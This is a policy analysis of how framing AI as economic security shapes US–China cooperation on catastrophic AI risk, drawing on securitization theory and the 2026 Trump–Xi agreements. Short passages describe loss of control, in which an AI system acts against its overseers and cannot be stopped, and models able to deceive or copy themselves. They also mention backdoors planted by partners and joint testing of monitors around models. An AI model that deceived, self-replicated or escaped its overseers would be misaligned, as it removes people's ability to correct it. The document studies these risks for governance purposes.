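# What framing AI as economic security does to international cooperation on catastrophic risk

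## Economic security, catastrophic AI risk and the joint work at issue

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Three days later President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

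The chip rule is an economic security measure, meaning one that protects a state's industries, technology and supplies from outside pressure, dependence or loss. The agreement on military decisions is meant to limit a danger both states face. A government that pursues both has to decide how much it can tell a rival about a technology it is trying to keep from that rival.

### What governments mean by economic security

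Economic security has no settled definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich market economies, called it "a loosely defined concept" in 2025 and noted that it overlaps with national security. The OECD describes it as a nation's ability to keep its economy stable and growing by becoming more resilient to internal and external threats. It covers strategic industries, supply chains, trade and investment flows, and cybersecurity. Officials worry, for example, about how few companies the semiconductor industry depends on. TSMC in Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies hold nearly 80% of the market for chip design software.

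Few major powers publish a strategy under this name. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts the EU, Germany and Japan among those that do, in CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*. The EU's first was the European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023), which lists four kinds of risk:

- weak supply chains, including energy supply;
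- physical and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure;
- leakage of technology;
- economic coercion, where another state uses trade or investment to force a change of policy.

The Commission places AI under the risk of technology leakage. It was concerned that knowledge of AI, quantum technology or advanced chips could strengthen the armed forces and intelligence services of states that would use it to undermine peace. In its view, an economic risk can then become a threat to national security.

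By December 2025 the EU's tone had hardened. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) defines economic security as the Union's ability to ensure security through a strong economy, "by anticipating, deterring and responding to potential or actual threats" that arise from its economic ties with other countries. The Commission announced a "paradigm shift" from reacting to events to using its existing tools systematically. These include anti-dumping duties, investment screening, export controls and a recommendation on research security, so the doctrine also affects universities, where scientists from rival states might work together.

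Japan put the idea into law in 2022 with its Economic Security Promotion Act. The act does not define economic security, but its full title gives the aim as ensuring national security through economic measures. It has four parts: securing supplies of critical goods, screening equipment in essential infrastructure, supporting critical technologies and keeping sensitive patents secret. The best-known official formula in the United States is the slogan "economic security is national security", from the 2017 National Security Strategy. China's 2015 National Security Law makes economic security the foundation of national security and requires security work to go along with economic and social development. China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 has a whole part on coordinating development and security. On this view, technological growth is a source of safety, and a foreign limit on that growth looks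 like a security threat.

Military security is narrower than economic security. It concerns armed attack, which governments guard against with armed forces, alliances and arms control. Economic security concerns harm done through ordinary dealings, such as a purchase, an investment, a withheld shipment or a research visit. The two overlap in dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and AI has a very wide range of such uses.

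In ordinary trade policy, governments normally treat exchange as a gain for both sides and consider what a barrier would cost. Under economic security, they also consider who could cut off whom, and may turn down a profitable sale or pay more for a safer supplier. The European Commission told member states and industry to be ready to accept such costs. Fabian Zuleeg, chief economist of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that firms will not accept these costs by themselves. In *The economics of economic security* (2025), he writes that each company minimises its own costs, so many end up relying on the same cheap but risky source, which exposes the whole economy. Zuleeg also warns that officials may label help for domestic champions as security. The label alone is therefore poor evidence that a measure addresses a real danger.

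A trade official has no particular reason to object when a company gives an AI safety technique to foreigners, but an economic-security official does if the technique would also improve a rival's products.

### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm that kills a great many people or does lasting damage to human society. This report is mainly concerned with three ways AI could cause such harm. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop or correct it. The second is a biological attack in which AI helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The third is a cyber attack in which AI helps someone break into the computers that run power grids, hospitals or banks.

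People disagree about how likely these risks are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), written after workshops with more than 300 participants, sorts opinion into three camps. The first sees AI as overhyped. The second sees it as a powerful but manageable technology, comparable to steam or electricity, whose main dangers come from misuse and careless deployment. The third expects systems that may escape human control. Biological and cyber attacks are a concern even for the second camp, whereas the risk of losing control depends much more on the third camp being right.

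All three kinds of harm would cross borders. Pathogens travel with people, malicious code spreads wherever computers run the same software, and a model able to copy itself could move to servers in another country. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects similar statements from each country. A Chinese standards committee told providers to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Four US senators warned that advanced AI could one day help in developing biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Because Wasil and Durgin searched for such statements, their collection shows that some senior people in both countries have this worry, but not how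 common it is.

Economic security fits these dangers unevenly. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

"Threat" here means the actors who might do harm and their capabilities, and "vulnerability" means the weaknesses that let them succeed. An economic-security official looks for the threat in a foreign government or company, which works reasonably well for a stolen model or a state-backed cyber attack. But if a developer loses control of an AI system, the threat grows out of poor oversight in its own laboratory, which is a vulnerability, and there may be no adversary. Keeping the technology at home would not remove that danger. It could still limit how many laboratories are able to cause it, which is a serious argument for controls on the technology on safety grounds.

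### Three kinds of joint work

Joint work between rivals can be as loose as two governments pursuing the same goal separately, or as close as a shared experiment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers in such work. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities. It could help the rival more than oneself. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology. And it could give a hostile partner an opening to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. How serious each danger is depends on what the partners share.

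Alignment research studies how to make AI models pursue the goals people intend. Rivals could exchange papers and code, send researchers to each other's institutes or run experiments on shared computers. A working method would make the recipient's model safer, which would also benefit the state that shared it if an accident in the rival's laboratory could reach its own territory. There is a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a clear common benefit and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

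Many alignment methods are harder to separate from the models they make safe. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This can make a model both safer and better at its tasks, so a rival who learns a better version of the method gets a better product. A method that only stopped a model from copying itself without permission would have much less commercial value, so it would be easier to give away. Shared computers raise a different problem, because a partner could use them for work nobody agreed to.

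Evaluation sharing covers structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Governments can share the general procedure, the software that runs the tests, the questions, the results, or access to the model. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is close to sharing only the general procedure, the most limited of these options. Both sides would save effort and could better understand each other's findings.

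The deeper forms of joint work reveal more. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction markedly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products. A tester who shares a new technique of this sort may therefore be sharing a capability. Tests of biological or cyber skills can also contain expert knowledge that a government would rather keep secret, and anyone who wants to build a dangerous system can use a reliable score to measure progress. A rival can also learn from the results how strong the other side's models are and where they are weak.

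Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could concentrate on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. This would avoid most of the leakage but would not address most of the catastrophic risk. The two governments also mean different things by safety, even when it concerns content. The Chinese standards that Wasil and Durgin quote list material that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. It is more promising to test control and supervision systems, the monitors that developers place around a model to catch dangerous behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues judge that joint work on these systems does not seem to carry the same risks as joint testing of the models themselves. Early trials also suggest that one party can run a test without exposing the test data to the other.

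Incident reporting means telling another government that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a line for this purpose (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The reporting state discloses the incident and gives enough detail to act on, so the receiving state has more time to repair software, look for a pathogen or block a runaway program. Reporting also helps protect the state that does it from being misread, since a government whose networks suddenly fail because of a foreign AI system may well suspect an attack.

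A useful incident report may reveal an unrepaired flaw, an ability the rival did not know the model had, or how the government noticed the problem. It can also hurt the company that built the model, whose market position an economic-security official, unlike a public-health official, has a duty to protect. The rules for reporting are much less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues class common incident standards with protocols, one of the areas they consider less challenging for rivals. Governments would have to agree what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who tells whom. Agreed rules would fill a gap, because existing public databases draw on news articles and miss incidents that never became public. But two governments can agree on rules without disclosing any incidents, and the difficulty will come when one first has to report something the other did not already know.

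### Against what should one measure the effect?

Rival states share less than friendly ones however their officials frame AI, so not all of that shortfall can be attributed to the economic security framing. The proper comparison is with the same rivalry under a different framing, such as one in which officials present AI mainly as a military matter or mainly as a hazard to everyone.

Write J(R, E) for the amount of joint work under rivalry R when governments frame AI as economic security, J(R, A) for the amount under the same rivalry and an alternative framing A, and J(0, A) for the amount with no rivalry. The effect of the framing is then:

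J(R, E) − J(R, A)

If the result is negative, the framing crowds out joint work: there is less of it than the same rivalry would have allowed under the alternative. If it is positive, the framing enables joint work. Comparing instead with a world without rivalry gives the sum of two different effects:

J(R, E) − J(0, A) = [J(R, E) − J(R, A)] + [J(R, A) − J(0, A)]

The last thing to set aside is the effect of the rivalry itself on cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states exchange two safety tests a year under an economic-security framing, would exchange three if they presented AI as a common hazard, and would exchange ten if they were not rivals. The framing then accounts for one lost test and the rivalry for the other seven, which the states would not regain by describing AI differently.

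The answer also depends on which framing economic security is compared with. Suppose the same two states would exchange no tests once their defence ministries took charge. Economic security then enables two tests compared with a military framing, but crowds out one compared with a common-hazard framing. A claim about crowding out therefore means little until its author names the alternative.

Nobody can observe J(R, A) directly, so the evidence has to come from moments when the framing changed and the rivalry stayed much the same, differences between two subjects within one rivalry, and the reasons officials gave for allowing or stopping an exchange. All of it is open to the objection that governments often adopt the language of economic security because relations have already got worse, in which case the worse relations may also have caused any later fall in joint work.

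A framing can also make the rivalry worse. Zuleeg points out that export controls can spur competitors to build up their own capacity faster and that subsidies can provoke retaliation. If that happens, an analyst who uses the later, more hostile rivalry as the baseline will miss part of the damage. A better baseline is the rivalry as it stood when governments adopted the framing, with any later worsening counted as an effect of the framing if there is evidence that the framing caused it.

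## What securitization theory says about naming a threat

When a government starts to treat AI as a security matter, its officials gain reasons for secrecy and control that they did not have before, even if the technology is the same. Securitization theory is the main academic account of how this happens. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. (In finance the word has an unrelated meaning, the pooling of loans into assets that a bank can sell.)

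### The Copenhagen School model

The model has five parts:

1. An actor with some standing, such as a minister, a general or a well-known scientist, speaks about a danger.
2. The actor names a referent object, the thing in need of protection. It may be a nation, an industry or humanity.
3. The actor claims that the danger threatens the existence of this object and that there is little time left.
4. An audience whose support matters accepts the claim or rejects it.
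5. If the audience accepts, the government takes exceptional measures, which break rules that would normally bind it.

The first three parts together are a "securitizing move", and many moves fail. In the 1998 book, a move succeeds only if it is also followed by emergency action and by a change in relations with others that comes from breaking the rules. According to Floyd (2019), in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?*, a threat to the "essential quality of existence" is enough to count as existential, so a state can face an existential threat without being at risk of disappearing. The model also leaves open whether the danger is real, so a government can securitize a small danger and neglect a lethal one.

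A one-sentence statement from May 2023 illustrates these parts. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object was humanity and the threat was extinction. The actors were the Center and the statement's signatories, including leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of them held no public office, so their standing came mainly from expertise.

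The audience was the public and the world's governments, and some of it was receptive. According to Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met AI industry leaders around the same time to discuss existential risk. But the statement proposes no exceptional measure and only implies one by the comparison with nuclear war. Partly because of that comparison, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the statement as a call for exceptional action.

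In the United States, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that October. It required developers of models above a certain size to report how they trained those models and what their tests found. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such requirements as normal politics, since drug and aircraft makers face similar ones. By the 1998 book's standard, then, the statement was a securitizing move that part of its audience accepted, but not a successful securitization.

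The result looks different when the referent object changes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The referent object was now the United States, and the proposed measure was a state-led race. Both texts concern the same technology, but the first gives the United States a reason to work with China, while the second gives it a reason to get ahead of China.

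### Security as office routine

Much security work, such as checking people and goods at borders, happens every day under ordinary rules and involves no emergency. The political scientist Philippe Bourbeau calls this the "logic of routine", which he sets beside the Copenhagen School's "logic of exception". Whether scholars find securitization can depend on which logic they apply. As Floyd notes, scholars widely accept, mostly on evidence of routine practice, that the EU has securitized migration. But Christina Boswell applied the stricter logic of exception to European migration control after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found no securitization.

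Most economic security policy is routine in this sense. An export licensing officer checks an application against a list of goods and destinations. An official who screens foreign investments looks at who the buyer is and what the company being bought makes. Both work under ordinary legislation, without declaring an emergency. But whoever drew up the list judged that certain foreigners would be dangerous if they had those goods, and officers apply that judgement each time they refuse a licence, without debating it again. An alignment researcher who wants to send code to a colleague in Beijing is more likely to run into a licensing officer or a university compliance office than an emergency decree.

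This could help joint work, because a licensing system can make exceptions more easily than an emergency ban can. It could also hurt, because a control list stays in force until someone revises it, whereas a leader can end an emergency with an announcement. A friendly summit may therefore change little about what a laboratory is allowed to share.

### Is economic security full securitization?

The 1998 book divides security into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Scholars have since written almost nothing about the economic sector, though they have written a great deal about the other four. Floyd points out that even a broad review of the theory's applications, *'Securitization' revisited* by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, leaves out the economic sector. She argues that this is because hardly any real economic cases fit the model of exception.

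Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had doubts about economic security themselves. Firms in a market economy are supposed to be able to fail, so a company cannot easily present its bankruptcy as a matter of survival. A major bank can, if its collapse would bring down the whole economy. In their view, a state faces an existential economic threat only when it may lose access to outside supplies. They also suspected that much talk of economic security is really about another sector, such as the military when a government worries that it cannot afford its armed forces.

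The European Commission uses economic tools to prevent leaks of AI knowledge, but the harm it fears is largely military. Economic security and military framings of AI may therefore reflect much of the same fear, and replacing one with the other might change international cooperation less than their names would lead one to expect. It would still change which ministry is in charge. Dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips is a more purely economic concern because it is about access to supplies.

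Floyd applied three looser tests of success to two events from 2013 to find out whether economic securitization exists. Mark Salter's test requires new powers for the executive. Sarah Léonard's requires a policy new to the issue in that political setting. Floyd's own test requires only that the actor, or someone under the actor's instructions, changes behaviour and justifies the change by referring to the earlier warning.

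In the first event, Russia pressed Ukraine not to sign an association agreement with the EU. It slowed Ukrainian lorries at customs, banned some imports and threatened to call in gas debts. President Vladimir Putin called the agreement "a major threat" to the Russian economy. In the second, the EU lent money to Cyprus on condition that large depositors in a failing bank bore part of the cost, and Cyprus had to restrict the movement of money to prevent a bank run.

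| Test of success | Russia and Ukraine | EU and Cyprus |
|---|---|---|
| Salter: new executive powers | No | No |
| Léonard: policy new to the issue | No | Yes |
| Floyd: action justified by the earlier warning | Yes | Yes |

Floyd's test is the only one under which the Russian and EU cases both count as securitization. Russia fails Léonard's test because it had used similar methods before, such as its 2006 bans on wine from Georgia and Moldova. The EU fails Salter's test because its treaties already allowed restrictions on capital in some circumstances.

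Floyd's test is easy to pass, however. Wæver has warned that if securitization doesn't require exceptional measures, analysts may be unable to tell it from ordinary political attention. Floyd answers that analysts must still show that the warning caused the action. That is hard to show from official justifications, especially if Zuleeg is right that governments may describe help for domestic companies as security.

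The policies described earlier also differ in which tests they pass. Japan's 2022 act gave the government new powers, so it arguably passes Salter's test. But parliament granted those powers through ordinary legislation, which is not the rule-breaking the 1998 book describes. The EU's 2025 policy relies mainly on using existing tools more systematically, so Floyd's is the only test it clearly passes.

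Framing an issue as economic security usually falls short of full securitization, because officials name a foreign danger but respond mostly through existing laws and offices. The framing is more likely to slow each exchange between rivals, and to require someone to defend it, than to stop all contact.

### Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

In most of these cases the referent object, or thing to protect, was a state or an economic union of states. In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) extended the theory to macrosecuritization, where the referent object is larger than a state. In the case of AI, it is humanity as a whole. A successful macrosecuritization can bring many smaller security concerns under a single large danger, as happened in the Cold War when governments treated local conflicts as part of a worldwide struggle.

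Buzan and Wæver explain that states and similar groups can easily present each other as threats, whereas appeals on behalf of all humanity have trouble finding an audience. There is no world government to accept such an appeal and act on it. Scientists who warn of a danger to everyone have to persuade several governments separately, and each government also hears from people who warn of a danger to the nation. This applies to China as well as the West. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces how China has taken positions in global security debates on issues such as nuclear weapons and climate.

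The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why appeals of this kind so often fail. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he argues that two ways of framing a danger compete for the great powers' attention. One takes humanity as the referent object, or the thing to be protected, and the other takes the nation. The great powers may agree on extraordinary action if the humanity framing prevails, but they put national power first if the national framing does, because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

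Sears looked at ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to humanity. In four of them the great powers reached at least partial agreement to act:

- the spread of nuclear weapons to more states;
- biological weapons;
- nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause;
- the hole in the ozone layer.

He classed six as failures:

- international control of atomic energy in the 1940s;
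- the prohibition of nuclear weapons;
- global warming;
- the later campaign over a climate emergency;
- loss of biodiversity;
- AI.

He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the count depends on some debatable choices. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, raises two of them in *Nathan Sears* (2023). The Biological Weapons Convention is an odd success, since the Soviet Union broke it and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The list also omits limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which Belfield suggests were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The AI case was also unfinished when Sears completed his work, before the United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a line for serious AI incidents.

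A more serious difficulty is that rivalry may cause both the national framing and the failure. Sears's own explanation suggests this, since the first of his three variables is how stable the distribution of power is among states. (The others are the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of leaders.) In the notation used earlier, isolating the effect of framing would require comparing J(R, E) with J(R, A), where the rivalry is the same. Sears's cases often offer something closer to a comparison of J(R₁, E) with J(R₂, A), where the rivalry changes along with the framing.

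Several of the successes came in the middle of the Cold War, so intense rivalry is not enough to produce failure. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Their attempt to agree on atomic energy had failed in 1946, when the Cold War was only beginning. But the terms also differed greatly. In 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to give up building a bomb that the United States already had, while the 1968 treaty let both countries keep their bombs. What the countries had to give up could explain the different outcomes, even if the framing had no effect.

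Biological weapons pose another problem for Sears's theory. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up these weapons for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a convention. The United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. A national security framing thus led to one of the best-known agreements to protect humanity.

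Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) doubt that framing is the main obstacle. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they study the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the idea that humanity has unlimited time ahead of it, and that policymakers within that system tend to treat even an existential danger as something people can live with indefinitely. On this account, getting officials to drop the language of national security would not be enough.

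Sears's cases support the limited claim that a national framing often accompanies failures of international cooperation and plausibly contributes to them. They do not show how much it reduces cooperation.

### The dispute over Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, brought this question into the AI debate with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that the United States must develop it before China does. The phrase "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the essay as a national securitization, in which the free world needs protection, the United States represents it, and the danger comes mainly from China.

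Critics use Sears's theory to argue against Aschenbrenner's essay. They say that presenting a race as a fact can help start one, because the readers it persuades will act as if they are in a race. Sears's cases suggest that great powers fail to control common dangers once they see them mainly as national ones. The critics conclude that a government that follows the essay's advice will find it harder to pause development, or to run a joint project with China, if the technology turns out to be uncontrollable. They also call Aschenbrenner's reasoning circular, because he rules out a pause on the grounds that there is a race, then argues that the race is necessary because a pause is impossible.

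One reply is that Aschenbrenner makes factual claims about how fast AI will improve and what China will do. If these claims are true, he is right to state them, and anyone who disagrees should show that they are false. This defends his forecasts better than his advice, because what China does depends partly on what Americans say and do. But the critics need evidence that Chinese policy responds to American framing, and Sears's historical cases cannot provide it.

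Another reply is that a national framing can protect everyone by accident. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule that AI companies must guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China cannot copy them. The rule would also keep the model from terrorists. Similarly, a government that fears a biological attack on its own people might require developers to limit what models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe the danger the critics have in mind, that if one country seemed close to a decisive system, a rival might attack its data centres to stop it.

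A government could take a middle position and treat only particular things as national security matters, such as the military uses of AI or the release of very capable models for anyone to download. It could then restrict these and still share work on safety. But it may not be able to keep the list short, since almost any advance in AI has some military use.

### Who speaks for humanity?

If a national framing is risky, the obvious alternative is to present AI as a danger to everyone. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed this approach for security policy in general, with humankind as the referent object (the thing to be protected). He warned that the national security frame could make existential threats worse.

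Hobson and Corry object that this is itself a securitizing move. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity, what threatens it and which emergency measures are justified, and that will most likely be the states and experts who already have the most power. In the worst case, a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in everyone's name. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading towards surveillance of the whole planet. Sears had begun to worry about this himself, and in reflections that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

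Their objection is conceptual, and they do not show that the problem has occurred with AI, but it could. If the United States told China that American control of advanced chips was necessary for humanity's survival, Chinese officials would have good reason to interpret this as a claim to permanent superiority, and they might distrust the next warning even if it was sincere. Framing AI as a threat to humanity probably helps the two governments work together only if both have a say in what that framing means.

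### Threats and risks in American documents

Governments can also talk about security without naming an enemy. In a threat-based framing, they name an adversary and justify emergency measures, such as secrecy. In a risk-based framing, they identify conditions that could cause harm and justify precautions, such as safety margins. For example, an official with a threat-based view of AI model theft tries to stop China from stealing a model, while one with a risk-based view looks for the weaknesses that would let anyone steal it. The second official has more to discuss with a Chinese counterpart, who has similar weaknesses to repair.

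Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined which of these framings Americans use for AI. They applied 30 subject labels to passages in 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press, then counted how often each label appeared and which labels appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared in the same passage as "risk" 66 times, "threat" seven times and "adversary" only once.

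In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from each institution's purpose. They also consider whether the party in power explains it, since most threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but they have too few texts to tell.

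Relations between the United States and China got worse between 2019 and 2023, yet the later document is milder. Rivalry alone evidently doesn't determine the framing, and officials have some choice. The wording is an incomplete guide to policy, though, because Biden's administration had imposed strict controls on chip sales to China a year before the 2023 order.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk-based framing is better suited to international agreement. They base this on theory, because their own study counted words and did not measure cooperation. They also argue that a risk-based policy can make people feel permanently insecure and justify ever more monitoring, since threats can pass but risks are always present.

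### Does "safety" mean the same thing everywhere?

Even if both sides chose the language of risk, they might not be talking about the same thing. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. To measure how strongly two words x and y attract each other, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

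NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

The closest neighbour of "safety" in the European texts was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that should work well, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that goodwill and technical adjustments will not be enough to align the governments'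 rules, because the governments use the same word for different objects.

The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the United States. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, 715 of which also contain "safety". "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety". The American scores imply about 2,000 windows, 280 of them containing "safety", so chance alone would produce about two shared windows, far fewer than the 14 observed. But the windows overlap, and a word that occurs once can appear in 15 of them, so the main American finding may rest on a single sentence. Trump also revoked one of the American sources, Biden's executive order, in January 2025.

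Guo and Zhang go further and argue that rivalry cannot explain the divergence, because the three governments are not competing over the same object. That does not follow, because two states can define safety differently and still compete for the same chips, engineers and customers.

The different meanings make it harder to share evaluations, but careful drafting can reduce the problem. Under an agreement to exchange "safety tests", American officials could receive results about political content and Chinese officials could receive results about reliability. An agreement to test whether a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen would be much less ambiguous. Testing is also a familiar topic in the Chinese texts, where the word for evaluation is the second-closest neighbour of *anquan*, at 0.226.

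## How the framing could block cooperation or help it

Two governments that agree on what to test still have to decide whether an exchange is worth making. Officials who think of AI as economic security pay closer attention to what the rival would gain, and this can stop an exchange. But the same officials can also help an exchange happen, because they tend to work in ministries that negotiate with the rival all year.

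### How it could crowd out joint work

Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival. An official who worries about them may see a test method that makes both countries' models safer as a bad deal if the rival's models would improve more. Any rivalry produces some of this worry, but critics of the economic-security framing say the framing adds to it by keeping attention on who is ahead.

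In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how leading AI companies in the United States first presented their work as a benefit to humanity, then within about two years increasingly presented it as a contest with China, a message that wins government resources and support from both parties. Werner agrees that the United States should keep its lead but, like Aschenbrenner's critics, warns that talk of a race can start one. Chinese officials who believe the message may race harder or try to stop the United States by force, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, and either response would seem to justify more American restrictions.

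Werner's evidence for this loop is thin. One example is the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that China announced in May 2024, after the American chip controls. But this was the third such fund, and China set up the first in 2014, long before the controls.

The framing also encourages secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. In another, Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. A government that gives up cooperation for secrecy may therefore still lose its lead.

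It also matters who handles a request. If an export licensing officer lets a testing method go to Beijing and it later improves a Chinese product, the officer may have to answer for it. Nobody will credit the officer if the method prevents an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Refusing is therefore less risky for the officer, even when the exchange would make both countries safer.

Finally, safety rules can come to look like a handicap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow a country down, and that winning the race makes it more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so any lead a country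 gains by dropping its rules may soon disappear. Abiri also argues that good rules often help companies, though much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation.

Abiri argues that this thinking reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Trump's position in 2026 partly fits. He agreed to an incident channel with Xi in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In June he had signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Neither step forces an American company to slow down. Abiri's argument is therefore more convincing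 for agreements that would restrict companies than for warnings or exchanges of test methods.

### How it could enable joint work

Joint work requires talking to the rival, which economic officials already do. In September 2026 Bessent proposed AI safety notifications to a Chinese vice premier at a meeting that also covered tariff cuts, according to Lawder and Slodkowski's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026). Defence officials also talk to their counterparts, but have little they would willingly sell to them.

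Trade gives negotiators things to exchange. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a "Board of Trade" to decide on tariff cuts for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and that China had promised to buy American farm products. A country that expects to gain less from a safety exchange could ask for trade concessions, such as farm purchases, to make up the difference.

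Economic stakes are also easier to divide. Negotiators who can't agree to cut a tariff by five points can settle on two, but a government that believes it will not survive losing a race has no similar compromise to offer. Trade also gets presidents' attention. The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026, and officials expected a fourth in December. A safety proposal on the agenda of such a meeting reaches people who can overrule a licensing office.

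Rivals also usually find it easier to cooperate on economic matters than on military ones. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who expect to meet again can keep cooperating if each does so only as long as the other does, provided that each can notice cheating and survive it. A government that opens its market and gets nothing in return loses some sales and can close the market again, but if it disarms while its rival secretly keeps its weapons, it may be defeated before it can rearm. Lipson allows for exceptions in economic affairs, mainly over money, such as the American decision in August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold.

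Lipson's argument is about how much a cheated state stands to lose, and calling an issue economic does not change that loss. If China hid a runaway AI model, the harm to the United States would be the same whether the Treasury or the Pentagon had negotiated the incident channel. The argument applies better to exchanges the two sides can make in small steps, such as sharing one test method this year and another next year if the first exchange goes well.

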